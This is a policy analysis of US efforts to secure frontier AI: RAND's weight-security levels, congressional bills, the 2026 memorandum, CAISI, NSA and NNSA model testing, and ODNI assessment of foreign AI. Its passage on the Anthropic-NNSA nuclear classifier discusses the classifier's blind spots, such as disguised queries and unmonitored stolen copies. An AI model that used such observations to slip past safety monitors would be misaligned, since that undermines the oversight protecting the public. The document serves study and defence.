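The NSA's guidance lists good practices without specifying how much protection they add up to. RAND tried to answer that question for frontier developers. Its researchers identified 38 ways to attack the weights, defined five classes of attacker, and estimated which attackers could carry out which attacks. They then proposed five security levels, each with a benchmark list of measures. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. The levels correspond to them as follows:

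| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who attack opportunistically or with moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The 38 attacks fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The categories include running unauthorised code on the developer's machines and compromising existing passwords or other credentials. A developer can use the levels to find gaps in its security. For example, a company with excellent network defences that does not check its staff may stop outside criminals but still fall short of level 3.

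The estimates rest largely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. For each attack, the researchers looked for evidence of a real case. If they found none, they could still include the attack if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. This last rule let RAND use secret knowledge, but readers cannot check every item as a result. The feasibility scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The levels are therefore better for comparing defences than for predicting the chance of a theft.

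RAND was pessimistic about the highest security level. SecurityWeek reported that RAND thought current methods probably could not secure complex future models that have to interact with the internet. Commercial models do so constantly, so the strongest protection conflicts with how developers earn money. RAND also warned that companies might need to invest far more than they were on course to for sufficient security, and that they would have to start immediately.

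The 2026 RAND study estimates that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower security levels, because these largely match good industry practice. This is a cautious judgement, not an audit, and it concerns the protection of algorithmic methods. The framework is closely modelled on the one for weights, so the estimate is some evidence that developers have basic protections in place. It is not evidence that any company could keep out a determined state.

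The higher levels would change how a laboratory works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protection against highly capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, separate supply chains, and limits on remote work and travel. Their third level already introduces formal classification and compartments, which resemble intelligence agencies' rules. Researchers at such a company would know less about their colleagues' work and probably make slower progress. Some measures at the top two levels might also need government support and years of preparation.

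An outsider would struggle to check a company's claim to have reached a particular level. RAND accepts that companies have good reasons to keep details of their defences private, since a thief could use them. But it argues that officials and companies need a shared understanding of how much particular measures improve security in practice. Without one, a regulator or customer has to rely on the company's word.

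### The playbook bill

Members of Congress wanted the NSA to supply some of that understanding. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (AGORA, 2025), a House bill introduced in June 2025, would have required the AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending the most dangerous models from theft. According to FedScoop, Representatives Darin LaHood (R) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) helped lead the House effort, and Senators Todd Young (R) and Mark Kelly (D) introduced a companion bill that November.

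The House bill covered AI whose theft, in the NSA director's judgement, would pose a grave threat to national security, such as models that match or exceed human experts in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or AI research. It would have required the NSA to identify weak points in data centres and among developers, and the information that would most help a thief. The NSA would also have had to determine whether some levels of security would require "substantial involvement" by the government in building or overseeing advanced AI. This would have included describing a hypothetical project to build such systems inside a highly secure government facility.

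The bill told the NSA to interview experts, visit companies' AI development sites, and work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from nation-states. A first report to the congressional intelligence committees was due 90 days after enactment and a final report after 270 days. Secret assessments could go into a classified annex, but the NSA also had to produce an unclassified part with advice for companies and a public version of the final report, so developers without cleared staff would have received at least the general advice.

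AGORA marked both bills as proposed and not enacted when it collected the House bill in January 2026 and the Senate version, *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), in February. The House also included the playbook in its annual intelligence bill, as section 411 of the U.S. Congress text.

Congress passed a related duty instead. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes that year's intelligence act, which contains section 6601, described earlier. The section covers much the same subject, including sabotage as well as theft, and calls for strategies to detect attacks and recover from them. It lets the NSA lend computing resources to outside partners. But the text in AGORA has no deadline and requires no report to Congress. The section also drops the House bill's requirements for a public version and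 a study of government-run AI development. The House bill ordered the NSA to engage with leading developers, while the law only permits it to collaborate.

The playbook would not have regulated developers either. The House bill stated that its question about government involvement did not authorise or require any enforcement. The bill's main advantage over section 6601 was that companies and Congress would have known when to expect the advice and could have complained if it did not arrive.

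### Partnerships under the 2026 memorandum

Section 4(c) of President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the DNI and the NSA director 120 days to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. Malicious distillation was among the threats these partnerships were to counter. According to DiMolfetta, the White House had accused China in April of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

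The section lists what the partnerships may include, but does not require any particular service:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which friendly experts attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming)
- help with vetting employees
- joint research on security that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

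Several of these measures would give developers help they cannot buy. Unlike a commercial security firm, an NSA team testing a network knows which methods foreign services actually use. The government may also know that a job applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, which a company's check of references and criminal records would not reveal. Giving developers technical support on the same terms as defence contractors would make them users of the center as well as partners.

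Secrecy limits each kind of help. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a foreign service had recruited a company's engineer, it might be unable to tell the company without exposing the source. It could give a vaguer warning, such as advice to review who has access to the weights, but the company would not know how urgent the matter was. In a joint exercise, an NSA team might have to leave out its best techniques, because using them would reveal them to staff without clearances.

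The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged this difficulty in its August 2026 report, saying it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI companies and researchers about foreign espionage. The committee believed that faster clearances, or "one-time read-ins" that let a person receive a particular secret without full clearance, would greatly improve the country's ability to counter threats to commercial AI. The intelligence agencies would also benefit, because a company may find an intrusion in its own logs that doesn't appear in any foreign intercept.

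The same report directs the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the government's defences against foreign spies, to draw up a strategy for briefing AI companies. It also directs them to ask companies to volunteer any signs of break-ins, sabotage and attempts to extract a model's abilities. A developer might therefore hear from these two bodies as well as the four officials in section 4(c). The memorandum asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", but puts none of them in charge.

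Section 701 of the bill would give the AI Security Center a clearer role through a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. A statute would also be harder for a later president to undo than the memorandum. In August 2026, the committee was still recommending that the Senate pass the bill.

The 120 days under section 4(c) ended on 3 October 2026. The section does not require the agencies to name their partners, report what they have done or publish results. Even a successful partnership could produce little public evidence, because a company has little reason to advertise its weaknesses and the intelligence it receives may be secret. A weakness that a company fixed after a joint exercise, or a theft that it stopped after a warning, would be better evidence of success than the number of signed agreements.

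### Voluntary help or binding standards

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* treats the section 4(c) partnerships as voluntary. Voluntary partnerships have practical advantages. Attack methods change quickly, and an adviser can change a recommendation faster than an agency can rewrite a rule. An engineer may also be more candid about a weakness with an adviser than with an inspector who could fine the company. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect weights that are expensive to produce.

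Companies' candour depends on trust in the NSA, however, and the agency's two missions make that trust harder to earn. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. Section 710 of the Senate bill would have the NSA director evaluate whether that process is good enough at identifying flaws in AI. A promise to report all flaws found in a partnership to the developer would reassure companies more, but section 4(c) does not include one.

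The memorandum also puts some pressure on companies that sell to the government. Under another section, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year. This does not make a security partnership compulsory, but a company with large government contracts may find it harder to refuse an invitation from the NSA than a company with none.

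The argument for binding standards starts from the harm that a theft could do to other people. A developer loses its investment if its model is stolen, but a thief who uses the model to attack hospitals or power companies also harms other people. A developer acting sensibly in its own interest may therefore spend too little on security. RAND similarly argues that one security team's unusual view of a threat could have consequences far beyond its own company. Competition adds to the problem, since a developer that slows its research to improve security may lose ground to one that does not.

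Congress has already chosen binding requirements for developers that supply AI to the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework covers theft, insider threats, tampering and risky suppliers. It must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of a national security system. The definition of covered AI expressly includes model weights, source code and training methods, so the requirements could apply to a developer's own laboratory as well as to the copy it delivers.

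According to Lawfare, these standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that they will give vendors a commercial incentive to design secure products from the start. The incentive is strongest for companies that want Pentagon business. Section 1513 does not cover developers that do not sell to the Pentagon, or an unreleased model that the Pentagon has not acquired, even if that model is its developer's most valuable.

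The provision also addresses the main objection to binding rules, that they could slow AI development. The Secretary must weigh any slowdown against the security benefits and fit each requirement to the contractor's work. The provision required an update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but set no date for the finished framework. A strict standard might take years to reach contracts, and some of its technical details could be out of date by then.

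RAND's security levels suggest that the value of a legal minimum depends on the attacker. If most frontier developers already follow the basic measures, a legal minimum would require little more of them and would oblige a careless competitor to catch up. It may not protect weights from the most capable states, because current methods may not make that possible. Against those states, developers need the NSA's knowledge of foreign attackers and its help with testing and vetting more than they need another rule. But a voluntary program protects only the companies that join, and a foreign intelligence service can attack one that has not.

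## Testing shared between Commerce, Energy and the NSA

How closely a developer should guard a model's weights depends on what the model can do, so someone has to test its capabilities. In October 2024, President Biden divided that testing among the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the NSA in National Security Memorandum 25 (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Commerce would run the tests that required no classified information, and the NSA and the Energy Department would run most of the others. The memorandum bound only agencies, so companies could refuse to hand over a model.

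### The division of work in 2024

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, became the government's main contact for developers willing to submit models for testing before or after release. It was to run unclassified tests covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act autonomously. Its tests could also cover risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear risk and needed to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests.

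The AI Security Center's task was to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. CAISI and the center would therefore both test hacking ability, but they could use different material. CAISI could test a model on publicly known flaws and practice networks. The center could also use flaws the NSA had kept secret, or check whether a model could reproduce a method that a foreign intelligence service was using. Solutions to public exercises may also be in a model's training data, a problem that is less likely with secret material.

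The Energy Department was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The NNSA needed automated tests, a way for experts to question a model directly, and the technical and legal means to move a company's private model into a secure facility. It was to test models as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training to improve their performance. Testing after extra training gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

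Plans to test models for chemical and biological weapons risks were less advanced. CAISI was responsible for the unclassified tests, but Biden asked only for a roadmap for classified tests and a pilot project to provide the expertise and facilities for them. The planners had to consider how to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development, a real risk because the most direct way to find out whether a model can help make a weapon is to follow its instructions.

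The memorandum, dated 24 October 2024, set these deadlines:

| Due | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop the ability to run classified tests of hacking ability |
| 21 February 2025 | Energy | "Seek to develop" the ability to test for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 22 April 2025 | CAISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release, and publish testing guidance for developers |
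| 22 April 2025 | Energy | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it |
| 22 May 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats |
| 21 July 2025 | Energy | Start the pilot project for those tests |
| 21 July 2025 | CAISI and Energy | Send the President the first of their annual reports on test findings |

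Every deadline fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. He left the memorandum in force until June 2026. The annual reports went to the White House and did not have to be public, so outsiders have little information for checking the agencies' progress. The Energy Department had a head start because the NNSA was already testing a commercial model when Biden signed the memorandum. CAISI had also signed its first agreements with developers by then. The NSA's part is the hardest to judge because the results of classified tests would not be public even if the center met its deadline.

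### The rule on sharing results

Any agency that ran or paid for AI safety tests had to share the results with CAISI within 30 days after the tests ended. On paper this was the strongest link between the classified and unclassified sides, because CAISI would receive results without having to know about a test and ask for them. But the sharing had to be "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information", so classified results could go only to people with the clearance and the need to know.

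The rule helped with need to know, because an NSA manager could hardly claim that CAISI had no use for a finding when the President had ordered the NSA to share such findings. It did less to help with clearances. In another section, Biden told several departments and the intelligence agencies, but not Commerce, to use faster clearance procedures, where appropriate, to recruit people with AI skills.

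CAISI was also to be the main channel for warning a developer that its model could seriously harm public safety, even if another agency discovered the risk. This would spare a company contradictory demands from three departments. However, it would add a step for classified findings, because someone at CAISI and someone at the company would both need permission to learn the details.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

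On 20 November 2024, less than a month after the memorandum, CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a standing group that brings the agencies together to develop test methods, carry out joint risk assessments and organise red-teaming. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as CAISI, which chairs the group; the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

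This membership lets CAISI draw on experts it would struggle to hire. A nuclear physicist at a national laboratory can suggest which questions to ask about reactor fuel, and an NSA specialist can say whether a model's attack would work against a well-defended network. CISA's staff know which systems utilities use. The experts remain employees of their own agencies, so they must still follow those agencies' secrecy rules.

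NIST says the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, but does not name the newer ones. In March, a slide in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed only the founding members. More agencies may have joined after March, or NIST may have counted parts of departments separately.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI gets the models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two, which CAISI announced in August 2024 and later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National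 Security Testing* reports. The total gives little indication of how thorough the evaluations were, because an evaluation could be a few days of automated questions or weeks of work by specialists.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and information exchange. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A released model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing it mainly measures how reliably it refuses. Testing a version without the refusals shows what the model can do. An attacker who gets around the safeguards or steals the weights could gain much the same abilities.

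The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part. This lets an NSA specialist examine an unreleased model without the NSA negotiating its own contract. The main benefit of this civilian route for the intelligence agencies is that they see a new hacking ability before foreign hackers can use it, which gives the defenders of national security systems time to prepare. They also see a version of the model that customers never receive.

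CAISI in turn depends on the agencies for people who can tell whether a convincing attack plan would work, accredited rooms and computers for secret tests, and intelligence on what foreign hackers are trying to do with AI. Outside partners are a partial substitute. The NIST slides list agreements with RAND, universities, the AI testing organisation METR and others that give CAISI access to private test sets, but none of these partners can supply the NSA's knowledge of foreign operations. CAISI also has little money to build its own facilities. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story.

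A developer may be wary of the NSA's participation because the agency has two missions, and its hackers could learn from the same test how to use the model against foreign targets. The civilian agency acting as intermediary gives the company a partner whose job is testing and standards. In its announcement, NIST says that the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but does not say what an NSA evaluator may take back to the NSA.

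By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed the May announcement from its website without explanation, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* later cited people familiar with the matter who said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the June 2026 order. The same people said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order.

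A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together. América TeVé reports that Congress began asking in August why the publications had stopped, which is good evidence that they did stop, though it doesn't show who gave the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies, but researchers, utilities and foreign governments lost a source of test results that they could read without a security clearance.

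### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information has its own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is stricter than the classification order. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has formally declassified or removed from the category.

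Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is restricted from the moment it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret". Unlike information under the classification order, it needs no official's decision to classify it. The government has long held that this includes ideas private citizens work out for themselves. On that reading, a chatbot that worked out a new and correct detail of a bomb design by combining published physics papers could produce Restricted Data on a company's own server.

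The courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this view. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to block the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had no security clearance. The government dropped the case that year after a newspaper printed similar information, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

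A company therefore cannot judge its model's answers about nuclear weapons on its own, however much it spends. A physicist without a clearance can spot basic mistakes but may be unable to tell an answer that would work from one that would fail at a late stage. One who has a clearance would know, but is not free to tell the company. Even marking answers "right" or "wrong" can reveal a secret. If the company submits twenty values for the same quantity and the expert approves one, the company has learned the correct value.

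### How the NNSA tested Claude

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NNSA staff examined whether people could use the models for harmful purposes such as developing weapons. The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use.

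Testing the model in a classified environment solved the problem of judging its answers. A weapons scientist can ask a classified question, compare the reply with the true answer, and follow up on what the model got wrong. The company does not need to see any of this, but it also does not learn which replies were dangerous.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the tests, though it planned to share what it could with scientific laboratories and others so that they could run their own. The public therefore knows that the NNSA tested two named models, but not how they performed. The tests may have revealed an alarming ability, or only mistakes that would mislead a would-be bomb maker. The later decision to build a monitoring tool suggests that the NNSA and Anthropic thought the risk worth guarding against. But it is weak evidence about these two models, since a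 company might build such a tool to prepare for stronger ones.

### The classifier

After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic looked for a way to use the results outside the secure environment. They built a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories the way a spam filter sorts email. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they built it.

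The NNSA first drew up a list of "nuclear risk indicators", informed by its tests of Claude. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team, which made the rest of the work possible. A sign that somebody is trying to build a weapon can be much less sensitive than the information that person needs to build it.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and then had to test it. Real conversations would have been the best test material, but Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and did not want to give their chats to a nuclear weapons agency. The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted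 the classifier and repeated the process.

Anthropic could then run the finished tool on its own servers, without cleared staff or weapons data. It said that bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work. It promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar tools with the NNSA.

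In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and other news reports give this figure as 96 per cent accuracy.

These figures also imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were weapons queries. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons query. The errors made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of weapons queries, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were weapons queries, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 81 were harmless.

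The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, which is encouraging but doesn't show that false alarms are very rare. A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials to estimate the highest plausible error rate, which here is 3.7 per cent. Even a much lower rate would matter, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose users hold 100,000 harmless conversations and 10 dangerous ones, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 1,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 dangerous ones, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

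Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a useful blind test, but the testers used deliberately worrying prompts, while a patient spy would try to disguise their questions as a student's. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic, so its statement that the classifier works well there is based on these examples and the company's judgement.

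The classifier's design also limits it in other ways. It can check only for indicators that the NNSA was able to share, so it can't use the most telling sign of a weapons project if that sign is secret. It also protects only the copies of Claude that Anthropic monitors, not stolen ones.

Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. On the institute's page *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she calls Anthropic's promise security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

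Khlaaf's argument works well against the fear that Claude might recite a secret document, but less well against the possibility that a model could assemble public information into something the government considers secret, or help a weapons program with ordinary engineering. Biden's memorandum noted that AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. The NNSA's tests could help determine whether Claude could do anything comparable with nuclear physics, but the results are secret, so neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can show publicly whether the risk is real.

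The arrangement was also vulnerable to politics. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The spokesperson did not mention the nuclear tests separately. Ending the tests would have deprived the government of what they revealed about a model that the public could still use.

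### The 2026 memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its accompanying guidance (section 3(f)). Biden's memorandum covered the government's use of AI and also the dangers of commercial models, whoever used them. Trump's is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and making sure it works.

The White House organised the 2026 memorandum around four pillars. Adoption means removing barriers to the use of frontier models, and adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI to government needs. Assurance means ensuring that systems are reliable and controllable, and that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or substantially change a system the armed forces depend on. Accountability means that the national security agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or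 unlawful surveillance.

Most of the tasks follow from these aims. Agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could bring in the newest models from several suppliers. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Other sections require shared exchanges for AI models and data, a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on, and a training course for staff. Section 4(c) creates the security partnerships with developers, and section 4(e) makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection.

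Under section 5(f), the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the DNI had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. The methods must include ways to confirm that high-security AI systems meet requirements and continue to do so. The President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before any publication, and the Secretary and the DNI may classify them as needed.

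This gives the DNI a part in setting test methods that Biden's division of work did not. It could also help with sharing, since agencies that use the same method can compare results without explaining how they got them. But section 5(f) calls for methods and does not order anyone to test a particular model. The words "AI national security" are broad enough to include tests of whether a model could help a terrorist, but the rest of the memorandum points towards tests of systems the government intends to use. Testing a system's reliability does not show whether it could help someone attack a hospital.

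Several of the tasks in Biden's memorandum have no named owner in Trump's:

- acting as the developers' main contact for tests (previously CAISI)
- unclassified tests of unreleased models (CAISI)
- classified tests of hacking ability (the AI Security Center)
- nuclear and radiological tests (the Energy Department)
- planning classified chemical and biological tests (the Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI)
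- sharing test results with CAISI within 30 days (every agency that tests)
- warning a developer that its model is dangerous (CAISI)
- annual reports to the President on test findings (CAISI and the Energy Department)

The work can continue without Biden's memorandum. The Commerce Secretary had already made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing, and CAISI's agreements with companies do not depend on the memorandum. The June 2026 order, signed three days before Trump's memorandum, gave the NSA director a role in judging AI models' hacking ability. The Energy Department still has its responsibilities under the Atomic Energy Act. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could assign some of these tasks in secret. But an agency short of money or staff can more easily drop work that no published order requires. The nuclear tests and the planning for chemical and biological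 tests are most at risk.

Agencies that would otherwise have to end a company's contracts can use the memorandum's waivers for "test and evaluation arrangements". The NNSA could therefore have grounds to keep testing a model that the rest of the government had stopped buying.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* correctly describes a move from voluntary testing through a civilian standards body to testing "in-house", but it overstates how sharp the change was. Biden had already given the most secret tests to the NSA and the Energy Department, and CAISI continued testing commercial models after June 2026. The clearer loss was the rules that connected the two kinds of testing, above all the 30-day deadline for sharing results.

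White House officials may now provide that connection. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. Both men also review the test methods under section 5(f). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version on América TeVé cites two anonymous former officials as the AP's sources.

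Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the center might gain influence and money. The arrangement could also help the NSA and CAISI exchange secret results faster, because Cairncross and Kratsios deal with both. But an informal arrangement has no deadline, and CAISI would have no rule to cite if a result did not arrive.

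## How ODNI assesses foreign frontier AI

CAISI's agreements give it early access to American models. To assess Chinese models, US officials have to rely on what the developers release, public traces of their work, and espionage. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 put the DNI in charge of the intelligence side of these assessments.

### The DNI's task

In section 4(e) of the memorandum, the White House told the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of foreign AI that threatens national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". The task covers the technology, its uses, and foreign governments' AI policies. The memorandum defines the technology to include chips, cloud services, the preparation of training data, models, their security, and the applications that companies build on them. Section 4(e) could therefore cover intelligence work on a chip factory,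 a data-labelling company or a Chinese rule on exporting models. Because economic threats count, it could also cover an otherwise harmless chatbot that took enough customers from American companies.

Priorities matter because the agencies have more possible targets than their analysts and linguists can cover. But unlike most of the tasks around it, section 4(e) sets no deadline and requires no report, so outsiders can't easily tell what changed after June 2026.

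The administration had already made a similar recommendation in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* called for the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House bodies to work together to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also gave CAISI the job of evaluating adversaries' models. Section 4(e) has more force because it is part of a presidential directive rather than a list of policy recommendations, but it mentions neither CAISI nor the Energy Department.

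Congress also requires a broader yearly report on worldwide threats, under Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021. ODNI meets this requirement with its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) and its predecessors. Some presidential direction on AI is classified. President Biden's 2024 memorandum had a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, according to the White House text. Trump's replacement also calls for a classified annex, but the public cannot tell whether it covers the same subject.

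The National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that combines the agencies' views, prepares the yearly assessment with all 18 agencies. The CIA and the NSA collect much of the intelligence. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that tracking emerging technology had been his top priority since he took office, according to *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, based partly on Agence France-Presse reporting.

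All three organisations were changing as the task grew. ODNI had announced deep staff cuts, though the published total does not show how many technology posts were lost. The NSA was setting up its AI mission center. The CIA renamed its Directorate of Digital Innovation and took away the directorate's responsibility for open-source intelligence (information from public sources), according to ExecutiveBiz (2026), a trade publication that relays other outlets' reporting. That change could affect work on foreign AI because so much of the evidence is public. The effect depends on which office took over the work and how many people it assigned to it.

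### Evidence about a foreign AI program

Analysts can judge a foreign AI program from several kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spots:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and smuggling | Roughly how much computing power a developer could have | Chips rented abroad, undetected smuggling, and how well engineers use the chips |
| Data-center construction | The size of a site, its power supply and its likely opening date | Which models run there, and for whom |
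| Hiring | New lines of work, such as chip design | Secret projects and staff who move within a company |
| Published papers | Methods, model size and claimed training cost | Failed experiments and anything the developer leaves out |
| Tests of released models | Abilities, security flaws and political bias | Unreleased models and well-hidden backdoors |
| Secret collection | Plans, unreleased models and military contracts | Anything outside the source's view, and deliberate deception |

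Chip counts are an attractive measure of foreign AI capacity because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make them. Smuggling makes the counts uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The top of that range would support many more large training runs than the bottom.

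The more chips China makes itself, the fewer it needs to smuggle. In its threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) said that China had made progress on 7-nanometre chips with equipment it already owned. The office expected China to struggle to mass-produce high-quality versions without extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Such judgements help analysts estimate future computing power, but developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better software.

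Satellite pictures of a data center provide another way to estimate how many chips it can run. A site with 100 megawatts of power can run about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The pictures do not show whether the chips are training a frontier model or running a shopping website.

An analyst can also use published figures to check each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours in total. At that rate, the work would take about 57 days. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as six times the product of these two figures:

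6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Dividing the number of calculations by the reported chip time gives about 330 trillion calculations a second for each chip. This is about a third of an H800's rated speed at ordinary 16-bit precision, or a sixth at the lower precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both fractions are plausible for a large training run, so the reported chip time is credible.

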